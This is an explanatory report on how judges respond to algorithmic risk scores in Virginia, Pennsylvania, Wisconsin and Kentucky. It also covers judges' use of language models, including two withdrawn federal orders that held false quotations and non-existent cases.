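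The final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety from this reshuffling, although filling the same number of cells with riskier people should have reduced crime. In the 2019 version, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, but most other measures showed no clear change.

One likely reason is that the tool predicts poorly. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to their article, Stevenson and Doleac put its AUC at 0.579, not far above chance. They also trained a machine-learning model on much more information, including race, and it reached 0.591. This suggests that the task was hard, not that the commission built a bad tool. The tool had to distinguish between people who were already quite alike, because anyone with a violent record was excluded from the start.

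Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise harsher punishment, by raising the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300% for those with higher scores. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after it was introduced. Judges became harsher on high scorers, but their leniency towards low scorers increased by more, perhaps because they could cite a low score to defend their decision if the offender committed another crime.

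### Leniency towards young offenders

The other reason for the disappointing crime figures is that judges resisted the tool's most powerful predictor, youth. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get a diversion than older offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, whether or not the box was ticked. Their sentences were also about 23% shorter than those of comparable older offenders, according to the appendix.

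If the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime, this would be a mistake that would harm other people. Offenders just above the cutoff, whom judges locked up more often, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it.

But judges also sentence people according to how much they are to blame, and American law has long treated the young as less blameworthy. Every state, for example, has a separate justice system for juveniles. Stevenson and Doleac think judges were following this tradition, and one of their tests supports this view. Judges' departures from the tool didn't track the economists' own risk estimate, as they should have if judges had been correcting the tool's errors about risk. Among people with the same scores, judges were also more lenient towards women and the unemployed, which seems more likely to reflect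 mercy than a prediction about risk.

That doesn't show that the judges understood the trade-off they were making by being lenient. In *Breaking open the "black box"*, the research and advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know that youth adds 13 points may take an empty box as a sign of a bad record. Stevenson and the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin warned that judges might in this way "unknowingly and unintentionally use youth as a blame-aggravator".

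After Virginia introduced the tool, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older offenders, and their sentences grew by about 12%. If Virginia's judges believed that youth reduces blame, these increases look more like a mistake than the remaining leniency toward young offenders does.

The increase would have been much larger if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. In a simulation of full compliance, the gap between young and older offenders widened by 15 percentage points. Overall incarceration would have fallen by about 19 points among eligible offenders if everyone recommended for an alternative to custody had received one. Virginia could have had the smaller jail population it wanted, but more of its young offenders would have been in custody.

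So the leniency seems mostly to serve a legitimate aim that the score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that studies such as Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation count some deliberate leniency as bad prediction. This justification for leniency is weaker at a bail hearing, though, because the official reason for detaining someone before trial is to prevent future harm, and blame isn't supposed to matter yet.

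### The Tulane study and its different headline

Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) seems to contradict all this. It describes research by Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar, on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The "AI" in the title is the state's points-based risk tool. Ho found that the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

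The two headlines are compatible because they cover different groups of offenders. Ho's figures concern offenders who were recommended for leniency, and Stevenson and Doleac also found that these offenders received lighter sentences. But Stevenson and Doleac included the other offenders too, and found that harsher sentences for those without the recommendation cancelled out the reduction, so the tool did not cut jail time in Virginia overall.

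Ho's claim about reoffending is harder to accept. Among offenders recommended for an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of those whom judges diverted reoffended, compared with 25.7% of those whom judges incarcerated. Ho concluded that "following AI recommendations reduces both incarceration and recidivism". But if judges incarcerated people who seemed dangerous for reasons missing from the worksheet, those people would have reoffended more often whatever their sentence. The difference would then be evidence that judges chose well when they overrode the recommendations. The raw percentages can't distinguish the two explanations, but Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cutoff is evidence against Ho's, since the group that judges incarcerated more often had fewer new charges.

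The two studies agree more closely about race. Ho found that judges disproportionately rejected the tool's recommendations of alternatives for black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Stevenson and Doleac likewise report, in a version of their paper quoted by the AI Incident Database, that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants. Their appendix shows that black offenders got sentences about 12% longer than other offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

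The tool was 11 percentage points more likely to classify white defendants facing prison as low-risk than black defendants with the same guideline sentence, largely because of differences in prior incarceration, employment and marital status. Yet racial disparities in sentencing did not measurably grow across the state, probably because judges were already sentencing unequally without the tool. In the courts that responded to it most, however, black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac treat that result as a warning sign rather than firm evidence, because their measure of each judge's responsiveness is noisy and the most responsive judges may differ from the rest in other ways.

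### What the judges thought of it

In *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan examined Virginia's 2016 sentencing data and surveyed its judges. Of the offenders scored as low risk, 42% received an alternative sentence. The rate varied greatly between judges and between circuits.

Most judges agreed in principle that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a sizeable minority were very uncomfortable using the tool to do this. One reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Garrett and Monahan also found that judges got almost no training on the subject.

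A strong majority said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. This makes the 42% harder to interpret, because a judge may agree that an addicted shoplifter is low-risk and still send her to jail if the county has no treatment place. In the data, that decision looks the same as one made out of contempt for the tool. Research by Garrett and colleagues, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, suggests that judges divert more low-risk offenders where an alternative such as mental health treatment is available.

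Surveys also miss influences that judges don't notice. To look for one, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran a controlled experiment in which 340 judges sentenced a fictional defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. According to the results quoted in Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, judges without risk information had a 45.8% probability of incarcerating the poor defendant and a 59.5% probability of incarcerating the affluent one. With risk information, they were more likely to incarcerate the poor defendant than the affluent one.

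The researchers' explanation is that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame, because he had fewer choices, but more likely to reoffend, because he may soon need money again. They argue that seeing a risk assessment shifted judges' attention from blame to risk. If that is right, a tool can change a sentence even when the judge never consciously follows it. However, judges in an experiment have no real defendant in front of them, and the mercy that Virginia's judges showed to unemployed offenders suggests that judges keep some of their sympathy in real cases.

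### Pennsylvania's instrument, which judges ignored

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 officials in Pennsylvania, including 15 judges, about the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. The instrument is a points system running from 0 to 18, with 5 points for being under 21 and none for being over 49. The judges called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Only two of them regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did.

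Its output was easy to ignore. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if a defendant's score is low or high, and "NA" if it is in the middle. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, a background investigation of the defendant, before deciding on the sentence. A judge who reads it knows that the defendant is unusual, but can't tell whether he is unusually safe or dangerous.

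In 2010, Pennsylvania legislators ordered the state's Sentencing Commission to build a sentencing tool. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies about it, which were overwhelmingly negative. Many critics feared that the tool would worsen racial bias. The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts, including the display that showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The remaining tool satisfied the legal mandate but gave judges almost no information.

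Pruss traces the judges' indifference to that compromise and to two other features of the courts. Judges already had habits about presentence reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some hardly ever. The usefulness of the reports also differed by county. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two largest counties, they contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more. One judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Avoiding that extra jail time is a good reason for an override, especially when the defendant is low-risk and would otherwise soon go home.

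Information about the tool also didn't reach the judges. The pandemic disrupted the training planned for 2020, and several judges had to ask Pruss where on the form the recommendation appeared. One phoned a supervisor during the interview to check that the tool was in use. Another was attending an online judicial training session while talking to her.

Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms can't explain all this. A slim majority of the judges supported using risk tools at some stage of the criminal process, and many wanted more data. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the more detailed Ohio tool that the county already used. Other judges objected on principle, including one who said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but these objections usually came up later in the conversation.

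Judges have an interest in saying that no formula influences them. Pruss is open about her activism against such technology, and she spoke to only 17% of the judges she approached. But the commission, which had good reason to hope for a different result, also found that the tool had not changed how often judges ordered reports. The judges who agreed to talk also probably knew more about the tool than those who declined, some of whom said they declined because they were unfamiliar with it.

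### How much deference is left

Judges in neither state simply did what the risk tool recommended. Pennsylvania's judges had a tool for years without deferring to it, but that is weak evidence about what they would do with a visible score and a clear instruction. Virginia's judges had a clear instruction, and they rejected it more often than they followed it.

A difference of a point or two on Virginia's worksheet barely helps predict whether someone will reoffend, yet crossing the cutoff changed sentences by nearly a quarter. A judge who looks only at the ticked box can't know how close the case was, so it may be reasonable for her to give it some weight. But the score was a few pages away, and in borderline cases some judges gave the commission's cutoff more weight than the evidence about risk justified.

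This effect was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017, slightly below Garrett and Monahan's figure. Perhaps judges tried the tool, learned little from it that they didn't already know, and relied on it less, which would be a sensible response to an AUC of 0.579. Or they may have forgotten about it after the training ended. Judges had no good way to find out how informative the scores were, because the form did not show how often people with a given score reoffended.

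Virginia has since legislated to prevent judges from handing over their decisions. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* requires the judge or other responsible official to make every sentencing decision, and its definition of such tools is probably broad enough to include a points worksheet. Judges were already rejecting the tool's recommendation in more than half of the cases where it recommended leniency. The law does not help a black offender who is recommended for leniency if the judge uses the discretion that the law protects to send him to jail.

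## Bail recommendations in Wisconsin and Kentucky

A judge sets bail before a trial, so bail isn't a sentence. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. The law still presumes the defendant innocent, so the judge mainly has to consider whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until then.

The strongest evidence on how judges respond to recommendations also comes from bail decisions. Most research on the subject is observational, for example comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 such studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial, which is more informative, and a change in Kentucky law created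 conditions close to an experiment.

### Nine facts, three scores and a local rule

The Wisconsin trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, which ended in 2013. The trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), says the developers wanted scores that would be informative anywhere in the United States and would not require interviewing the defendant.

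A court employee looks up nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, such as past convictions and missed court dates. The facts do not include race or gender. They carry whole-number weights, which produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A yes/no flag marks an elevated risk of a new violent crime. The weights are public, so defendants can check how their scores were calculated, which Eric Loomis could not do with COMPAS.

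The PSA gives three scores, and a separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines them with local policy, state law and available resources to produce a recommendation. In Dane County, the formula recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing. Because each jurisdiction can have its own version of the formula, the same scores could lead to cash bail in one county and a signature bond in another.

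Some defendants given cash bail pay it and are released, and some given signature bonds stay in jail anyway, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

### Getting round the selective labels problem

Any trial of a bail tool runs into the selective labels problem, since nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem while consulting for a small-loans company. When a loan officer and the software disagreed, the company could tell who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused applicants had no loan to repay.

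In every Dane County case where the judge required cash bail, nobody can see how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers can't assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal record, because the judge may have required cash for a reason that the record leaves out.

The trial avoided this problem by randomising whether the judge saw the recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

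The method works because the two groups of cases are alike on average, so about the same share of people in each group, *s*, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows what *s* is. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts for the first year of the trial, which show how the calculation works.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
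|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Unnecessary cash bail | *s* − 52.4% | *s* − 53.1% |

People had to post cash unnecessarily if they would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond but did not get one. Their share is *s*, the share who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, minus the share who got one and stayed out of trouble. When one group's figure is subtracted from the other's, *s* cancels out. Seeing the recommendation reduced unnecessary cash bail by 0.7 percentage points and signature bonds followed by a new crime by 1.1 points. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error is roughly seven points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

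### The Dane County trial

The fullest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *PNAS*, September 2025), used a slightly updated version of the same 1,891 cases and adjusted for differences between defendants. It found no significant change in the judge's accuracy, either overall or for any of the racial and gender groups examined. Those cases are about 40% of the trial's total, and the article presents the results as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final findings.

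In a preprint of the article, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5% when the judge had. On balance, then, seeing the recommendation changed the decision in only about one case in eighteen. The judge would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway, presumably because the judge and the formula both relied on criminal history.

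This makes other figures on agreement weaker evidence of deference. In a 2019 national survey cited in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations of pretrial tools. But judges might have made most of the same decisions without seeing the recommendations.

When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge agreed in 85% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 89% after seeing it. The recommendation had some influence on which defendants had to pay, but almost none on how many, because the two changes cancelled out. About three quarters of defendants got a signature bond in both groups.

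#### The tool and a language model on their own

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the formula had made every decision. No court worked that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The range is fairly narrow because the formula was harsher than the judge. In most disagreements, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the defendant's later behaviour is on record. The judge required cash when the formula recommended a signature bond in only 7% to 9% of all cases, and these are the cases where the result can't be observed.

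The best-supported finding is that the formula was too harsh. Used alone, it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, without clearly preventing more releases that ended in a new crime. In the published results on new crimes, its total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's only for non-white defendants. The preprint also reported significantly higher error rates for missed court dates and violent crimes.

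Whether the judge does better than the formula overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a signature bond followed by a new crime. The judge does better if the first error is at least 1.78 times as bad as the second. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The researchers tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the formula was clearly better.

They then gave the same nine facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too chose substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, in every group. This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot to set bail from a short list of facts. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, or about what a model would do with the police officer's account, which the judge had but Llama 3 did not.

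#### How many judges took part

The article does not report how many judges took part. It refers to "the same human judge" deciding cases with and without the recommendation, while the county's documents refer to several "Commissioners", the officials who hold these hearings. The number matters because the trial randomised cases, not judges. Nearly two thousand cases can provide a good deal of evidence about the judges who decided them, but a small group of judges may not resemble judges elsewhere.

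#### The final report

Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the results for the whole trial in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The results confirm that the recommendations changed decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the Commissioner had the printout and 58% when the Commissioner did not. But across all the cases in the trial, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the Commissioner had the printout and 27% when the Commissioner did not, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

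Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low ones. Or bail may make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail, while the other 95% would act the same way under either.

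If they are right about bail, "accuracy" has an odd meaning in the 2025 article. Its method counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if he would also have committed it after posting cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A judge could therefore become more accurate in this sense without preventing any crime.

Dane County extended the PSA to all eligible defendants in custody without waiting for these results. A memo by the county official Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all of them from 3 January 2020. The interim report came out seven months later and warned that it was too early to draw conclusions. Few counties test their tools this rigorously, and Danser and colleagues rightly praise Dane County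 for it, but the county's decision did not rest on evidence that the PSA improved decisions there.

An individual Commissioner could still have a good reason to follow the PSA. At a 2018 hearing described in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured a signature bond. If his own reasons were evenly balanced, even weak evidence could reasonably decide it. The man came back to court two months later, but in October he broke his promise to appear, according to PBS Wisconsin. That doesn't show that the decision was wrong, since some people miss court even when the estimate of their risk is sound.

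### Judges who override

Unlike the Dane County trial, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares individual judges. It found that in another American city, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

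The researchers also had to deal with selective labels. They used the random assignment of cases to judges, which gives judges similar defendants on average. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have detained, so their cases provide evidence about how those people behave after release.

The study covers 62 judges, so the successful minority is only about six people. Angelova and colleagues collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used, to find out what these judges did differently. The better and worse judges both used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges chose information that mattered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people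 with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct.

This is a problem for the usual argument for human oversight, that a person can notice what the software leaves out. Most of these judges seem to have taken into account things they would have done better to ignore. But this doesn't justify requiring every judge to follow the algorithm, because that would discard the judgement of the few who improved on it.

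### Why the two findings are compatible

In Dane County the judge did better than the formula, at least in avoiding unnecessary cash bail, whereas Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different tools, courts and comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared all of the judge's decisions with all of the formula's, while Angelova and colleagues measured the effect of each judge's overrides.

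The cut-off for a recommendation can also make a good predictor perform badly. Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. A judge requires cash from 20 people, 10 of whom are among the 25. She makes 25 errors, because 10 people post cash unnecessarily and 15 commit a crime after she releases them. A tool recommends cash for 50 people, including 20 of the 25. It makes 35 errors, 30 of them unnecessary cash bail, so the judge is more accurate. But suppose that 12 of the 20 people whom the tool ranks as riskiest are among the 25. If the county raised the cut-off so that the tool recommended cash only for those 20, it would make 21 errors, fewer than the judge.

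Dane County's formula was harsher than its judges, so the formula's cut-off may well explain part of its poor result. The cut-off is unlikely to explain all of it, because the PSA's scores for missing court were poor predictors of who would miss it. The county's Commissioners may also have been unusually good. If a tenth of judges can beat an algorithm, a trial with few decision-makers could include some of them by chance.

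Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the judge's overrides improved when the recommendation was available. Other work suggests that it is best to replace judges' decisions with a model's only selectively. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data behind Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions where they made those mistakes improved results, but the benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on how one valued the different errors.

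In Dane County, showing the recommendation only when it was likely to help would have made little difference. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found, showing it for defendants with high scores and a violence flag, would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

Judges in the 90% would have done better by following the algorithm more often, while those in the successful 10% were right to trust their own judgment. A judge can't tell from experience alone which group she is in, because she never finds out how the people she detained would have behaved if released. A court would have to compare her overrides with the algorithm's recommendations.

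### Kentucky and the cost of being wrong

A judge may also follow a recommendation because it protects her if something goes wrong. Researchers can look for this in Kentucky because judges there had risk scores before they had recommendations. According to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, judges began to receive recommendations when the state reformed its bail law in June 2011, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off.

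Megan Stevenson, co-author of the Virginia study, evaluated the reform in 2018 and found, as Esthappan reports, that judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell just as sharply as administrative support for the tool faded. This is weak evidence for an accountability gap, because judges would have had a good reason to keep using a tool that gave them lasting protection from blame. The pattern fits better with judges responding to pressure from the court administration and then returning to their old habits. That would be rational reliance only if they stopped because they had learned that the tool didn't help.

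In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied the effect of the recommendation itself. Judges saw the risk scores both before and after recommendations began in June 2011, so the recommendations told them little new about a defendant's risk. Any resulting change in how they treated similar defendants must therefore have come from something other than the prediction. Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases (30–40% in another version of the paper). For example, a 40% increase would raise the number of lenient decisions from 30 to 42 in every 100 such cases.

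Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can say that she followed official advice. The finding fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Judges could also learn from a recommendation what the state wants them to do, or which scores it regards as low. A judge who became more lenient for these reasons would be following policy rather than avoiding blame.

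Angelova and colleagues have some separate evidence that blame matters. According to Esthappan, they found that judges were more likely to override the algorithm with a harsher decision after a salient event, such as a violent crime by an unrelated defendant whom a local court had released. That crime is almost no evidence of the risk posed by the next defendant, but it reminds the judge what could happen to her if she releases him.

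Even if Albright is right about blame, the recommendation may not have made decisions worse. A judge who fears blame only for releasing people will detain too many of them. Protecting her from blame when she releases someone could bring her closer to the decision she would have made if wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining people had the same consequences for her. Reducing the blame on the judge also doesn't by itself create an accountability gap, because she still has the power to decide and can still be required to explain her decision. There would be a gap if "I followed the recommendation" were accepted as a full answer and nobody had to defend the cut-off behind it.

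### What judges say they use the scores for

Esthappan, a sociologist, interviewed 27 judges about this in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. He also spoke to lawyers and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. Names such as "Judge Hall" below are his pseudonyms for the judges.

Hall acknowledged that when a victim wants the defendant locked up, judges sometimes cite the score as cover for deciding otherwise. Others said they feared ending up in the newspaper after releasing someone. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges opened by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they disagreed with a score, they said they were deciding "despite" it, then gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

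Some of these overrides sound reasonable. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In another case she detained a man with a low score because he was accused of using a gun with an extended magazine, and the tool did not account for weapons. Garcia may have been correcting for the tool's omissions, or she may have given the current charge too much weight, as Kleinberg and colleagues found judges tend to do. An interview can't settle which, because it doesn't show whether she was right about the risk.

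Judge Brown's account is closer to plain deference. He said he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score and decides whether he agrees, but when he has had no time to prepare, he opens the file and goes straight to the score. Hearings in these courts typically last about five minutes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the quantitative research that judges rely too much on such tools, but an average over many cases could hide this kind of reliance on busy days.

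Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to protect the legitimacy of their decisions. His evidence supports the claim that judges do this, but doesn't establish how often they do it or how many decisions it changes. The score changed only Hall's explanation if he had already decided to release the defendant, but it changed the outcome if he would otherwise have given in to the victim. Albright's result suggests that scores do sometimes change outcomes.

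The case for an accountability gap is stronger for some defendants than for others. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the case may reach the news, and judges in two of the four courts face elections. A score may soften the criticism, but the public can still blame the judge. Esthappan found no comparable public process for people whom judges detained or restricted unnecessarily, and judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. A detained defendant can't prove that he would have returned to court, because he never had the chance. This gap would exist even without software. A low score at least gives his lawyer something to cite, but the judge can answer that he should be held despite the score.

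## Judges who use language models

A judge who consults a risk score still has to write her own reasons for the decision. A language model can write those reasons for her, summarise the filings, look for precedents and draft the order she signs. The reasons are supposed to show that a judge weighed the case, but software may now have produced them.

A language model's draft order comes with no error rate, unlike a risk score. Language models also invent material (hallucination), including court cases that don't exist. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects examples from court documents, had found about 1,600 examples in 35 countries. He explains that legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily produce a convincing fake, and the only way to detect it is to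 look it up. Even if only one citation in 100 is false, an order with 30 citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.99³⁰, assuming the errors are independent).

Many American judges have at least tried these tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work, and about 22% used it daily or weekly, according to Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. One in three allowed it in chambers (the judge's own office), and one in four had no official policy on it. Judges interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true rate of use may be lower.

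Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu that before a hearing he has a tool turn the filings into a timeline. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the case. Because he decides first, the decision remains his own. The timeline is harder to judge, because he could notice a missing event only by reading the filings himself. He says he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes".

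### Two withdrawn orders

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. Three weeks later, the defence lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion, and he withdrew it the next day. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made, including a claim to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It attributed other quotations to court decisions that did not contain them. It also said that courts had refused to dismiss lawsuits that they had dismissed, a serious mistake because the defendants were asking for dismissal.

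Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a similarly flawed order that same week. On 20 July, he temporarily blocked a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools and universities. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), his temporary restraining order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants who had not been sued. It also misquoted the law. The state's lawyers asked for a clarification two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. The replacement still cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not appear to exist, according to *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

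Grassley asked both judges in October whether AI was involved. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers prohibited this, but he had told staff about the ban only orally. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file.

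Both said that their chambers normally review every draft several times, and that this one was published by mistake before any review. The two letters are nearly identical at this point, and each calls the document "a draft that should have never been docketed". Neither judge said who published it or whether he had read it first. The explanation also fits Mississippi rather poorly, since a seemingly non-existent case survived in the corrected order, when everyone in chambers knew that something had gone wrong. (Nobody has established that AI produced that particular citation.)

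Neals has since put his ban in writing. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. Printing the cases is a good check against invented ones, which staff won't find in the database, but it won't catch a mistake about a real case's outcome unless somebody reads the printout.

### Who answered for the errors

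Both judges wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct, but neither said what he had done. Grassley welcomed their candour, but in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* he argued that the role of the intern and the clerk "ultimately doesn't matter", because a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

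This seems right, and it avoids turning the intern and the clerk into a "moral crumple zone". The intern broke a rule, but only the judge could issue an opinion, and Wingate accepted that it was his job to make sure the cases in his orders were real. He had first called the errors "clerical", meaning that they did not affect his core legal reasoning.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, did not accept this. In October 2026 it threw out the longer-lasting injunction Wingate issued in August 2025 and ordered the district to give the case to another judge. According to the extracts in the National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the appeal judges objected that Wingate had deleted the invented facts without explaining why the order should still stand. They thought he would be tempted to prove his first view right.

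The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a similar claim from Eric Loomis's judge. The Fifth Circuit had more evidence, because it could see exactly which statements were false. Its ruling was not only a penalty for using AI, since the panel also found Wingate's legal analysis very poor. It blamed "the district court—or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for misreading the law, and nobody outside Wingate's chambers could tell which parts of the reasoning were his.

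In both cases, lawyers for one of the parties found the errors. They had the money and motive to check every quotation, which a prisoner representing himself usually does not have.

Judges signed other people's drafts long before language models existed. In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, written by the plaintiffs' lawyer, that cited at least one invented case. An appeals court called it "regrettable" that the trial court had not noticed, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. That judge may never have used a chatbot. But an Oklahoma judge told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research himself, and his order cited two non-existent cases, as the law firm Dechert reports in *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A judge can reasonably trust a clerk whose earlier work she has checked, and she can ask the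 clerk where a quotation came from. She has much less reason to trust a chatbot's answer just because it is well written.

### What the courts' own rules require

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, a month after the CorMedix opinion. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, summarised it for Grassley. Judges and their staff should:

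- not delegate core judicial functions, including deciding cases;
- take extreme care when using AI on novel legal questions;
- review and independently verify everything that AI produces;
- consider whether to disclose that they used it.

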